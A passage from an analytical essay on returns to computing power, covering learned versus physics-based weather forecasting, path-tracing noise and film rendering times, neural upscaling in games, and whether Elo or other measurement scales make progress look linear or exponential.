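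The earlier linear trend could not have continued long after 2020. A program with a median score of 92.4 out of 100 can gain fewer than eight more points, roughly what one more tenfold increase in computing power would have added at the old rate. Measuring further progress in protein prediction requires a harder task, such as predicting how several molecules fit together.

### Weather models that learn from past weather

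A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it. The best known is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In the early 2020s, technology companies began training neural networks on decades of past weather data instead. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were among the first to rival the IFS.

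ECMWF then built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours ago, then repeats the step on its own output to forecast further ahead. ECMWF put it into daily operation alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that it was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

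*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single GPU. In tests on 2023 weather in the Northern Hemisphere, it was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS in the medium range, so its forecast for day six was about as good as the IFS forecast for day five or five and a half. A common rule of thumb among meteorologists is that forecasts gain about one day per decade, so this lead equals five to ten years of normal progress.

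By Thompson and colleagues' trend line, cutting computing power to a thousandth should have added about 1 °F to the error of a three-day forecast. Energy is only a rough guide to the number of operations, but the AIFS clearly does not lie on that line.

Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid. The IFS has points about 9 kilometres apart on 137 levels of the atmosphere, while the AIFS has points about 30 kilometres apart on 13 levels. A physics-based model that coarse, with a correspondingly longer time step, would need roughly 400 times fewer operations than the IFS, but its forecasts would be much worse. The AIFS, a learned model, stays accurate on the coarser grid.

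ECMWF's researchers have since extended the AIFS to ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports wave-height errors about 10% lower than those of the centre's operational wave model, equivalent to about one extra day of lead time.

These scores somewhat overstate how good learned models are. Developers often train them to minimise the squared error, which favours forecasts between the possible outcomes. If there is an even chance of 30 °C and 40 °C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35 °C, even though neither outcome is 35 °C. Across a whole map, this blurs the forecast. Lang and Magnusson note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first generation of learned models lacked the small-scale detail of real weather. Moldovan and colleagues found that the AIFS forecasts rainfall of more than 10 millimetres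 too rarely and is slightly worse than the IFS at forecasting it. They also say that training the model in a way that blurs its forecasts more would have raised their headline scores, but they chose not to do so.

### Record heat and strong winds

People need warnings most when the weather is at its worst, so it matters whether learned models can forecast extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast. Over all of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. The researchers then kept only the cases that broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month, which left about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, counting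 each grid point and time separately. In these cases HRES did better at almost every lead time.

The learned models underestimated record heat, and the error grew as temperatures went further beyond the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble extrapolating beyond the weather in their training data. A physics-based model does not depend on past weather in the same way, because its equations also apply to unprecedented heatwaves.

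A test that covers only record-breaking days ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do very well on it. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on the cases in which the *forecast* exceeded the old record, and HRES performed best on that test too.

Zhang then examined the scoring itself with Biegert and other statisticians. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) graded 2022 forecasts from HRES and three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, in several ways. HRES tended to win under scores that counted only the records that actually occurred, while the learned models generally won under scores that also counted false alarms. The learned models' typical mistake was to miss a record, while HRES more often forecast records that didn't happen.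 Neither kind of score treats these mistakes equally. The first kind ignores false alarms, and one score of the second kind penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

They traced most of the difference to calibration, which is whether a model forecasts records as often and as strongly as they occur. The models differed less in their ability to tell likely record days from unlikely ones. Forecasters can correct poor calibration afterwards with simple statistics, which is encouraging for learned models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a score that includes such a correction. On that score, GraphCast generally beats HRES for monthly records when both start from ECMWF's data.

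Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the underlying mistake is comparing single forecasts. GraphCast's forecast is an average of possible outcomes, so it will rarely be extreme, while HRES's forecast is one possible outcome. Weather services mostly rely on ensembles, sets of forecasts with slightly different starting points or settings, to estimate probabilities. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the IFS ensemble with two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, on temperatures over land in 2022.

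The learned ensembles beat the IFS at every lead time tested, for record heat as well as ordinary temperatures. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction lowered the IFS figure to 9–16%, so much of its failure on this measure was also due to poor calibration. On a score for probability forecasts of record heat three days ahead, the corrected IFS improved on the raw IFS by 14%, WeatherGen by 21% and WeatherNext2 by 24%. This is strong evidence about heat, but it covers only one year and doesn't include wind or rain.

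Learned models do less well at forecasting wind near the ground. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared forecasts from the ensemble version of the AIFS, in operation since July 2025, with wind speeds measured at 9,246 weather stations. From July to November 2025, the uncorrected IFS ensemble was substantially better at every lead time, up to 15 days. Statistical correction removed much of the gap, and the remaining difference was significant mostly at short lead times. The AIFS's coarser grid may be part of the reason, because local hills and coastlines strongly affect wind.

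On present evidence, physics-based models still have an advantage in some kinds of forecast, but it is small given that they use a thousand times as much energy.

### The computing power behind a cheap forecast

The energy figures cover making a forecast, not training the model. Moldovan and colleagues report that training took about three days. Each copy of the model occupied four GPUs and each training step used 16 examples, so if every example had its own copy, the run used 64 GPUs. Three days on 64 GPUs is enough GPU time for the trained model to make about 110,000 ten-day forecasts. If energy is proportional to GPU time, and a physics-based forecast takes a thousand times as much energy as a learned one, then training used as much energy as about 110 physics-based forecasts, or about a month of forecasts at four a day. ECMWF must have used more energy on experiments and earlier versions,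 but training does not cancel out the saving.

Producing the data for these models takes even more computing power. Developers train most of them on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over recent decades. ECMWF made it by running a physics-based model over the whole period and continually adjusting it to match old observations. The AIFS also needs a description of the current atmosphere to start from, and ECMWF still produces that with its physics-based system. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations have begun to appear, so this dependence on physics-based models may not last.

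These comparisons show that forecasts improved while the computing power needed to run them fell, but not how much a learned model would gain from ten times as much training compute. The latest improvements to the AIFS came mainly from something other than more training compute. Moldovan and colleagues made it 4–6% more accurate overall than its predecessor, and they credit most of the gains outside rainfall to more training data and more recent analyses of the atmosphere.

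Rainfall forecasts improved by about a day of lead time, for a different reason. The earlier version sometimes predicted negative amounts of rain, so the team changed the last step of the network to replace negative numbers with zero, which takes almost no computing power. To check that the change caused the improvement, they trained the new model again without it, and its rainfall forecasts were about as good as the old version's.

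## Realistic image rendering

Rendering means computing an image from a description of a scene's shapes, materials, lights and camera. Films and games have used enormous increases in computing power for rendering, but to many viewers the pictures seem to have improved much more slowly than the computers. Unlike in chess, theory gives the rate at which one important error, the graininess of the image, falls as computing power grows. The error follows a power law, so when computing power grows exponentially, image quality improves linearly in the unit that graphics researchers normally use.

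### Averaging random light paths

The computer scientist James Kajiya introduced path tracing in 1986, and it is now one of the most popular ways to make photorealistic images. A pixel's brightness depends on all the light that reaches the camera from the pixel's direction, and that light can take infinitely many routes, bouncing off walls, skin or water. *Ray Tracing using HIP* (2026) explains that a path tracer picks a limited number of routes at random, works out how much light each one carries, and averages the results.

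For example, at one pixel on the edge of a soft shadow, half of the random paths reach the lamp and return a brightness of 1. The other half hit an obstacle and return 0, so the correct value is 0.5. With one path per pixel, every such pixel comes out white or black, an error of 0.5. The typical error falls to 0.25 with 4 paths, 0.05 with 100, and 0.005 with 10,000. Some neighbouring pixels come out too bright and others too dark, which viewers see as grain, or noise.

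The rate follows from a rule about variance, the average squared error, which appears in Physically Based Rendering's *Monte Carlo*, part of a standard graphics textbook. If one path has variance V, the sum of n independent paths has variance nV. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so

variance = V / n

typical error = √V / √n

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many paths.

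Random sampling takes a lot of computation, but it avoids the exponential growth of a search tree. A path with ten bounces involves about twenty random numbers, two for each new direction. A program that tried every combination of ten values for each number would need 10²⁰ paths per pixel. With random sampling, the error falls at the same rate as paths are added, however many numbers each path involves.

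Programmers can also reduce noise without adding paths. Importance sampling sends more paths in the directions that most of the light comes from, although Physically Based Rendering's *Improving Efficiency* gives an example in which a poor choice of directions makes the noise worse. Spreading the samples evenly, instead of placing them entirely at random, can make the error fall faster than in the formula above, according to *Perceptual error optimization for Monte Carlo animation rendering* (2023).

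### Noise and decibels

Suppose computing power doubles every two years for twenty years, and a studio uses all of it to trace more paths for the same scene. Each pixel then gets 1,024 times as many paths, and the noise in the image falls by a factor of 32.

Researchers usually report such improvements as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). It is the most widely used metric in work on real-time path tracing, according to *RL-based Stateful Neural Adaptive Sampling and Denoising for Real-Time Path Tracing* (2023). The formula is

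PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(peak brightness² / mean squared error)

Doubling the number of paths halves the mean squared error, which adds 10 × log₁₀(2), or about 3 dB. In this table, the noise starts at 10% of peak brightness.

| Year | Paths per pixel, relative to year 0 | Noise, % of peak brightness | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 20 dB |
| 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 26 dB |
| 8 | 16 | 2.5 | 32 dB |
| 12 | 64 | 1.25 | 38 dB |
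| 16 | 256 | 0.63 | 44 dB |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.31 | 50 dB |

The shape of the graph depends on how noise in the six images is measured. Noise falls by five percentage points in the first four years and by about a third of a point in the last four, so its graph flattens and progress seems almost to have stopped. PSNR rises by 6 dB every four years, which makes a straight line. The ratio of peak brightness to noise doubles every four years, from 10 to 320, which makes an exponential curve.

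If a path tracer takes one second to trace the first path for every pixel, the first doubling of the number of paths takes one more second and the tenth takes 512 more. Each doubling raises the signal-to-noise ratio by the same 3 dB.

### Blinn's law

Studios rarely use twenty years of hardware improvements to render the same scene faster. In the 1980s the graphics researcher Jim Blinn observed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant", known in the industry as Blinn's law. Physically Based Rendering gives two reasons. A film has a deadline and may have over a hundred thousand frames, which limits the time available for each. And when computers get faster, artists would rather use more complex scenes and better algorithms than finish early.

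| Film | Released | Reported rendering time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Tron | 1982 | up to 6 hours |
| Toy Story | 1995 | 7 hours on average |
| Cars | 2006 | 15 hours on average |
| Cars 2 | 2011 | 11.5 hours on average, 80–90 in some sequences |
| Monsters University | 2013 | 29 hours on average |
| Coco | 2017 | 50 hours in complex shots |

The Tron figure comes from Cartoon Brew's *Computer Animation Before 'Toy Story'*, and the Cars 2 figure from Data Center Knowledge. Sources conflict on Toy Story. *The Stuff of Dreams*, by Pixar's co-founder Alvy Ray Smith (1998), gives an average of seven hours per frame. A blog post quoted in MasterMaq's *Rendering Frames at Pixar* gives two hours, and is also the source of the Cars figure. TechRadar's *25 years of magic* gives "up to 30 hours". Smith's average is the most credible because the film's 114,000 frames took about 800,000 computer hours,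 or about seven hours each.

These hours also don't all measure the same thing. Pixar (2018) explained that Coco's 50 hours are the time a single core would have needed, so 50 cores would finish the frame in one hour. Core-hours can far exceed elapsed time. According to AIwire (2016), one shot in Disney's Moana would have taken 27 years on a single core, but took 88 hours because the studio rendered its 111 frames in parallel. That is about 2,100 core-hours per frame, or 24 times the 88 hours that elapsed.

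The table therefore supports Blinn's law only loosely. Reported times rose about sevenfold between Toy Story and Coco, much less than computing power did. But studios were also buying more machines. *The Making of Toy Story*, by Pixar's Henne, Hickel and colleagues, reported that the film's main render farm had just over 300 processors. Fortune (2015) put the number at about 3,000 for The Incredibles and Cars, and about 20,000 for Monsters University and Inside Out. So the computing power used for each frame grew considerably faster than processor speed.

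Much of the added computing power went into detail. Sulley, the furry blue monster in Monsters, Inc., had 1.1 million hairs in 2001 and 5.5 million in the 2013 sequel. Coco's city of the dead had seven million lights, according to AIwire (2018). These numbers don't measure how much better the images look, since nobody would call the second Sulley five times as realistic.

Better software sometimes cut rendering time by as much as years of hardware progress would have. Pixar's engineers estimated that Coco's most complex shots would take 1,000 hours per frame. Better handling of the lights reduced that to 450, then 125, then 75, and changes in how the artists lit the shots reduced it to 50. The total reduction was twentyfold, equivalent to more than four doublings of computing power.

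Studios choose how long a frame may take, so Blinn's law doesn't measure the return on computing power. The same scene does render faster on a new machine. As with BP's supercomputers, the purchases show only that the buyers thought the extra computing power was worth having. Some of that power saved artists work instead of improving the image. Older renderers needed many manual adjustments to produce convincing shadows and reflected light. A path tracer produces both automatically and has essentially one quality setting, the number of paths per pixel.

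For a long time, that convenience took too much computing power to be practical. Kajiya's 1986 image of two spheres, only 256 pixels on each side, took seven hours to render on a computer that cost about $280,000 at launch. Pixar adopted a path tracer for its films only around a decade ago. A studio that doubled its computing power in 1990 would still have had far too little to make a film this way, so the benefit came suddenly, after decades of growth in computing power.

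Enderton and Wexler argue in *The Workflow Scale* that speed matters most to an artist when it changes how the artist can work. They write that smaller gains "are merely consumed by Blinn's Law". An artist will still leave a render to run overnight if it takes five hours instead of ten, but cutting a render from a minute to a second lets the artist move a lamp and see the effect at once.

For Toy Story 5, released in 2026, Pixar used a new renderer, RenderMan XPU, that runs on GPUs as well as ordinary processors. In VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026), Pixar staff reported that interactive work ran up to nine times faster. AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026) gives Pixar's figure of up to four times faster for one sequence of the film, which AMD has not independently verified. The filmmakers also wanted 50 Buzz Lightyears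 and 50 toy horses in the same shots, and the first shots to include all 100 crashed the software and the computers.

The new renderer was also more accurate, which the filmmakers did not always want. A dog pillow came out brighter than before because the old renderer had left tiny holes in its surface that exposed the dark inside. The artists adjusted the lighting until the pillow matched the look they had approved.

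### Where the speed went in games

Games follow Blinn's law by design. A game that runs at 60 frames a second has a sixtieth of a second to render each one, however fast the chip is. But graphics hardware has improved enormously. *How Long can Graphics Chips Exceed Moore's Law?* (2002) put the growth in graphics performance at close to a doubling every six months. In *Shaders*, the industry analyst Jon Peddie compares NVIDIA's GeForce 256 (1999), which had four of the parallel units now known as shaders, to its RTX 4090 (2022), which has 16,384. The number of units doubled twelve times in 23 years, and each unit also got faster.

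A large part of this increase went into showing more pixels more often. A player who moved from a 640 × 480 screen at 30 frames a second to a 4K screen at 120 sees 108 times as many pixels per second, so the 4,096-fold increase in units amounts to a 38-fold increase for each pixel. If a game used all of that to trace more light paths, the noise would fall only about sixfold.

Matt Pharr (2005), in *The Quiet Revolution In Interactive Rendering*, asked whether film images were a million times better than game images, since a film frame took roughly a million times as long to render. He roughly estimated that film renderers used only about 3% of a processor's arithmetic capacity, mostly because of software overhead and time spent waiting for data, which accounted for a factor of 30. A GPU could do ten times as many operations per second as the processors that studios used, which accounted for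 another factor of ten. Better film images and the more efficient algorithms in games accounted for the remaining factor of 1,000 to 3,000. Comparing rendering times alone would therefore make the returns to computing power look much worse than they were.

One of Pharr's examples was a game character that its designers had modelled with two million polygons, the flat pieces that make up a surface. The game drew it with 5,287 triangles, 380 times fewer pieces, with little loss of visible detail. Game developers do this by storing the fine bumps in a separate image, which the program uses to shade the large triangles as if the bumps were still there.

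### Errors that viewers can't see

The polygons also show how the limits of human vision can hide progress. Suppose a game draws a round head 300 pixels wide with an outline made of straight edges. With 10 edges, the outline is up to 7 pixels from the true circle. With 20 it is about 2 pixels off, with 40 about half a pixel, and with 80 about a tenth of a pixel. Doubling the edges takes about four times as many triangles over the whole surface and cuts the error to about a quarter. By that measure, returns aren't diminishing, but hardly any player would notice the increase from 40 edges to 80.

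Noise can become invisible in the same way. An ordinary display shows 256 levels of brightness in each colour, so one level is about 0.4% of the maximum. The noise in the decibel table drops below one level shortly before year 20. After that, PSNR would keep rising by 3 dB per doubling, but the picture on the screen would hardly change.

The location of errors also matters, because the human eye is less sensitive to errors that alternate rapidly from one pixel to the next than to errors that form blotches. *Perceptual error optimization for Monte Carlo rendering* (2020) takes advantage of this. In one example, its method starts with four samples per pixel and keeps a subset that spreads the error in a fine, even pattern. The result looks substantially better than a plain average of all four. PSNR doesn't measure this improvement, because it depends only on the size of the errors, not where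 they are.

Researchers could test perceived realism directly by showing viewers the same scene rendered with 1, 4, 16 and more paths per pixel, asking them to compare the images, and plotting their judgements against the computation used. Such studies seem to be scarce. Without them, nobody can say whether perceived realism grows as a power law, a logarithm or an S-shaped curve that levels off once the noise is invisible.

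### What an infinitely fast chip would leave unsolved

For ACM SIGGRAPH's *Do We Have Enough Shaders?* (2024), Peddie asked Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, whether graphics chips were now fast enough. Sweeney replied that developers could easily use another tenfold increase to raise resolution and frame rates and to make shapes and lighting more precise. But he thought that even infinitely fast chips would not let them produce humans "indistinguishable from reality", because they lacked good enough algorithms for faces, body movement and dialogue.

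Smith had made nearly the same distinction in 1998. He expected faster machines to fix the crude look of video games, but not to solve the problem of controlling human-like characters. Woody, the cowboy in Toy Story, had 712 animation controls, 212 of them in his face, and Smith thought a realistic human would need thousands, too many for an animator to handle. At one doubling every two years, computing power doubled about 13 times in the 26 years between the two men's remarks.

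This problem causes bias, an error that stays the same however many paths the program averages. If the description of a face is wrong, averaging more paths reduces the noise in the image but doesn't correct the face. An image's mean squared error is its variance (the noise) plus the square of its bias. Suppose bias adds a constant error of 2% of peak brightness to the images in the decibel table. After twenty years, PSNR would be just under 34 dB instead of 50, and further doublings would barely raise it.

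Published PSNR figures usually don't measure this bias, because researchers compare an image with a much cleaner rendering of the same scene. If a face looks like wax in both, the image can still get an excellent score.

Sweeney thought AI trained on large amounts of data about human interaction might close the gap by the end of the decade, perhaps on GPUs no faster than those of 2024. If he is right, realism could improve sharply with hardly any change in computing power per frame. Training such a system would also take computing power, which his estimate for GPUs leaves out.

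### Guessing most of the pixels

Neural networks already make it possible to render images of a given quality with much less computation. Developers train a denoising network on pairs of noisy and clean images until it can predict the clean image from the noisy one. Film studios also use denoising, and Pixar's RenderMan 27 can denoise an image while an artist is still adjusting the scene.

If a denoiser made an image with 4 paths per pixel as accurate as one with 256, the improvement would equal the gain from six doublings of computing power, or twelve years of progress at one doubling every two years. But denoising introduces bias, because the network sometimes reconstructs a fine texture or faint shadow incorrectly. This bias is often worth accepting when there is time for only a few paths per pixel, but less so for a film frame with thousands, where little noise remains to remove.

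Games also use networks for upscaling, which turns a small image into a larger one, and for frame generation, which inserts new frames between those the game has computed. NVIDIA's DLSS 3, introduced in 2022, does both. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at NVIDIA, told the magazine Communications of the ACM that DLSS 3 produced up to seven of every eight pixels in a game such as Portal. This would be the share if the game computed a quarter of the pixels in every second frame and none in the frames between. He said it could raise the frame rate from about 20 to about 100 a second, a gain that would otherwise take more than two doublings of hardware speed.

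Catanzaro explains that a game may display 400 million pixels a second, while people need a million samples or fewer to be convinced that a scene is real. Most of the remaining pixels are predictable from their neighbours and from earlier frames. But the predictions can fail, causing shimmering, jitter and distortion, especially in detailed scenes that change rapidly, according to the same article. Darwesh Singh, whose company Bolt Graphics is developing a rival kind of chip, told Peddie that neural approximations are less accurate than real computation.

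The speed figures come from NVIDIA, and independent measurements that hold quality fixed are harder to find. A frame rate reached with DLSS 3 is also not entirely comparable with the same rate from a faster chip. If DLSS 3 generates half of the frames at 100 frames a second, the game itself computes only 50. The generated frames make movement look smoother, but they can't show the effect of a button the player has just pressed.

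## Whether the straight line depends on the choice of scale

Chess ratings are the best-known evidence that computers improve in a straight line, but they are one of several possible units for chess skill, as decibels are for image noise. Exponentiating a measure that rises linearly gives one that rises exponentially, and taking the logarithm reverses this. If both versions contain the same information, the straight line partly results from the choice between them.

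### Two rating systems with the same predictions

Several of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo ratings was really an exponential rise in quality. He responded in his next post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, by describing a second rating system he called ExpElo, in which a player's rating is the exponential of their Elo rating. The ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings predicts the result of a game, just as the difference between their Elo ratings does.

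To see why the predictions match, let R be a player's Elo rating and define the player's strength as

s = 10^(R/400)

A's expected score against B is then

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The ratio s(A)/s(B) gives A's odds of winning or, strictly, of scoring points, since a draw counts as half a win. If A's Elo rating is 100 points higher than B's, A is 1.78 times as strong, so its expected score is 1.78 / 2.78, or 64%, the same figure that Elo gives. Because the two scales give the same predictions, no game could show that one is right and the other wrong.

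Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computing power. The table shows three ways to describe a program that improves at this rate.

| Computing power | Elo gain | Winning odds against the original program | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
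| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |

If computing power grows exponentially, the Elo gain rises in a straight line, the odds of winning rise exponentially and the expected score flattens out. The odds follow a power law in computing power with an exponent of about 0.6, so ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by about 4, and doubling it raises them by about 52%. If computing power doubles every two years, the odds double about every 3.3 years.

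Switching from Elo to winning odds removes the linear growth but not the diminishing returns, since an exponent of 0.6 is below one. Thorstad's claim that performance grows less than in proportion to hardware therefore holds on both scales. His stronger claim, that exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth at best, fails for chess if winning odds are a fair measure of performance. Winning odds also seem to meet his challenge to supply a metric that rises exponentially, unless he can explain why Elo is more plausible.

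Changing the unit also affects how absurd a claim sounds. If computing power had grown 33-million-fold, as Thorstad's transistor count did, the slope above would imply a gain of about 1,800 Elo points or, equivalently, a 35,000-fold gain in winning odds. Many people would accept the first figure but find the second absurd.

Winning odds aren't a uniquely correct unit either, because they depend on what counts as winning. Suppose two programs play a best-of-three match instead of a single game, with no draws. The program with a 242-point advantage wins 80% of games but 90% of matches, so its odds rise from 4 to 1 to almost 9 to 1. In a best-of-five match they are more than 16 to 1. Tenfold computing power multiplies the odds by about 4, 9 or 16, depending on the length of the match. In the best-of-five match, returns to computing power look more than proportional, although the programs and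 machines are the same in all three cases.

### Is Elo the natural measure of chess skill?

Felten accepted that the two systems were mathematically equivalent but still thought Elo was the natural measure. Arpad Elo had proposed it long before the debate about AI, and chess officials had adopted it. The US Chess Federation also sorts players into skill classes (master, expert, A, B, C and so on), each 200 points wide.

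The early date supports Felten, because it means nobody chose Elo to make computers look slow. The skill classes are weaker evidence because they are just as regular in ExpElo. A 200-point advantage multiplies a player's winning odds by 3.2, so each class is 3.2 times as strong on that scale as the one below.

Sami Liedes, a reader, commented on the CITP post that we can only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary, as is any conclusion drawn from how fast that number grows. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of pictures an image recognition program gets wrong.

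Felten conceded more than he had to, because chess results show how often one player beats another as well as who is better. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, both Elo and ExpElo predict that A will score 76% against C. A ranking predicts only that A will probably outscore C. Games between A and C could refute the 76% prediction, so the ratings contain information that a ranking lacks. But games can't show whether to add the two equal steps, as Elo does, or multiply them, as ExpElo does.

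In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) regards winning odds as a true ratio scale, with a real zero at the strength of a player who always loses to everyone. But he doubts that being good at chess is the same thing as having high winning odds. The best programs would never lose to a human however many games they played, yet we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. They do find moves that no human would, but he thinks they win mainly because losing at that level takes a clear mistake, and they don't make any.

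Error rates, Felten's alternative, have a similar problem. Suppose an image-recognition program's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, which looks like slowing progress, but the error rate halves at every step. The better description depends on what the program is for. If a person has to correct each mistake, the second halving saves half as much work as the first. If the job requires 100 correct answers in a row, the chance of success is almost zero with a 20% error rate, 0.6% with a 5% error rate and 8% with a 2.5% error rate, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the last halving.

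### Felten's rating ceiling

Felten expected the dispute about the shape of the chess graph to end soon, because nobody can play better than perfectly. He estimated a perfect player's rating from the rate at which strong players make mistakes. A player who makes a non-optimal move 1% of the time and plays 50 moves per game averages one mistake every two games. Felten assumed that half of her games would contain no mistake. Against a perfect opponent she would draw those games and, at worst, lose the others, so she would score at least 25%. That would put her rating within about 200 points of the maximum. If her mistakes fall at random, about 61% of her games contain none, and the gap is less than 150 points.

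Research by Ken Regan suggested a ceiling of around 3,600 for chess ratings. In early 2018 the leading program, Stockfish, was rated about 3,400, and Felten thought AlphaZero might be at 3,500. Since the best rating had been rising by about 50 points a year, he expected it to level off within a few years.

Enthusiasts' rating lists have since put the strongest versions of Stockfish somewhat above 3,600, so that number is not a fixed limit on ratings on such lists. This doesn't refute Felten, because each list's zero is arbitrary and its ratings depend on the opponents and the time allowed per move.

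The draw rate between the best programs is a better guide. Lewis reports that top programs would now draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from positions that favour one side. Frequent draws are expected near perfect play but don't prove it, because a player can make a small inaccuracy in a drawn position and still draw. This evidence suggests Felten was roughly right about ordinary chess, even if his figure for the ceiling was too low for some rating lists.

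The choice of starting position also changes the ratings. Suppose the stronger of two programs wins one game in a hundred from the normal position and draws the rest. It scores 50.5%, an advantage of about 3 Elo points. If organisers instead use unbalanced positions and let each program play both sides, the stronger program might win with the better side and draw with the worse one. It would then score 75%, an advantage of about 190 points. Near the ceiling, the choice of openings can therefore make progress look fast or slow.

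### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists had a similar dispute over whether human sensation could be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years in the 1930s, but its 19 members never agreed. One member argued that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations.

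The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had used as its example, thought the members were really arguing about the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how far their numbers can be changed without losing information. The table covers the three kinds that matter here. He also recognised a fourth, the nominal scale, whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

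| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Can it show equal yearly gains? | Can it show equal yearly percentages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | No | No |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Yes | No |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Yes | Yes |

The ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale. 90 °F is twice 45 °F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are about 32 and 7, a ratio of more than four. The ratio of two temperature changes is the same on either scale, so a 20-degree rise is twice a 10-degree rise whether both are measured in Fahrenheit or both in Celsius.

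Elo is an interval scale, while winning odds form a ratio scale. Taking the logarithm of any ratio scale produces an interval scale, so both are valid under Stevens's classification. The classification rules out calling a player rated 2,800 twice as good as one rated 1,400, but it does not determine which scale to use on a graph of progress.

Loudness has also been measured on two scales, which differ much as Elo and ExpElo do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Gustav Fechner studied the smallest differences in a stimulus that people can notice in 1860. He assumed that each just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation, and concluded that sensation is the logarithm of the stimulus. Stevens instead based his scale on listeners' judgments of how many times louder one tone was than another. On the modern version of his scale, loudness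 roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the power of the sound, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.3. People's hearing was the same in both cases, but Fechner started from equal differences and Stevens from ratios.

Claasen's law looks very much like Fechner's. Elektor's version was even about "perceived progress", but nobody had measured the smallest improvement in a computer that users would notice.

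### How much memory makes a computer twice as useful?

Claasen's law has no fixed zero. Changing the unit multiplies the number by a constant, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into an addition, which moves the zero. This is why the popular memory example, which may not be Claasen's own, gives a different answer in each unit.

| Unit for 128 MB of memory | Number of units | Usefulness (logarithm to base 2) | Memory needed for twice the usefulness |
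|---|---|---|---|
| Kilobytes | 131,072 | 17 | 16 terabytes |
| Megabytes | 128 | 7 | 16 gigabytes |
| Gigabytes | 1/8 | −3 | 16 megabytes |

If usefulness is the logarithm of memory measured in gigabytes, the computer's usefulness is minus three. Doubling that gives minus six, so making the computer "twice as useful" would mean removing most of its memory.

Each doubling of memory adds one step in every row, but the percentage gain depends on the unit. Going from 128 to 256 megabytes raises usefulness by a seventh if one counts in megabytes, but by a seventeenth in kilobytes.

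Swan's argument against runaway technological change still holds if the zero of usefulness is moved, but his numbers change. His sequence for technology began 2, 4, 16. If the zero were ten steps lower, it would begin 2, 4,096, 17 billion. Both sequences are double-exponential, but the second requires technology to grow much faster, so the choice of zero matters when judging whether industry could keep up with the first few doublings of usefulness.

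### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

Stevens counted any consistent way of assigning numbers as measurement, which the psychologist Joel Michell thinks is too generous. Michell (2004) writes in *History and Philosophy of Measurement* that to measure something is to estimate its ratio to a unit, as when a table is 1.8 times as long as a metre rule. Length has such ratios whether or not anyone measures it. Psychologists would have to show that intelligence does too, but according to Lewis's summary of the criticism, they assume the quantity exists when they build their statistical models. Michell (1997) warned that such doubts remain until someone gives a principled answer.

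If Michell is right, it may make no sense to ask whether machine intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially. That would be equally a problem for people who hold either view.

Researchers can check for an interval scale without assuming one. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed one method, conjoint measurement, which uses the joint effect of two things on a third. To apply it to AI, suppose that a strong model does exactly as well on medium questions as a weak model does on easy ones, and exactly as well on hard questions as the weak model does on medium ones. The same improvement in the model then makes up for either increase in difficulty, so in that sense the two increases are equal. If this held for many models and questions, researchers would have good evidence for an interval scale.

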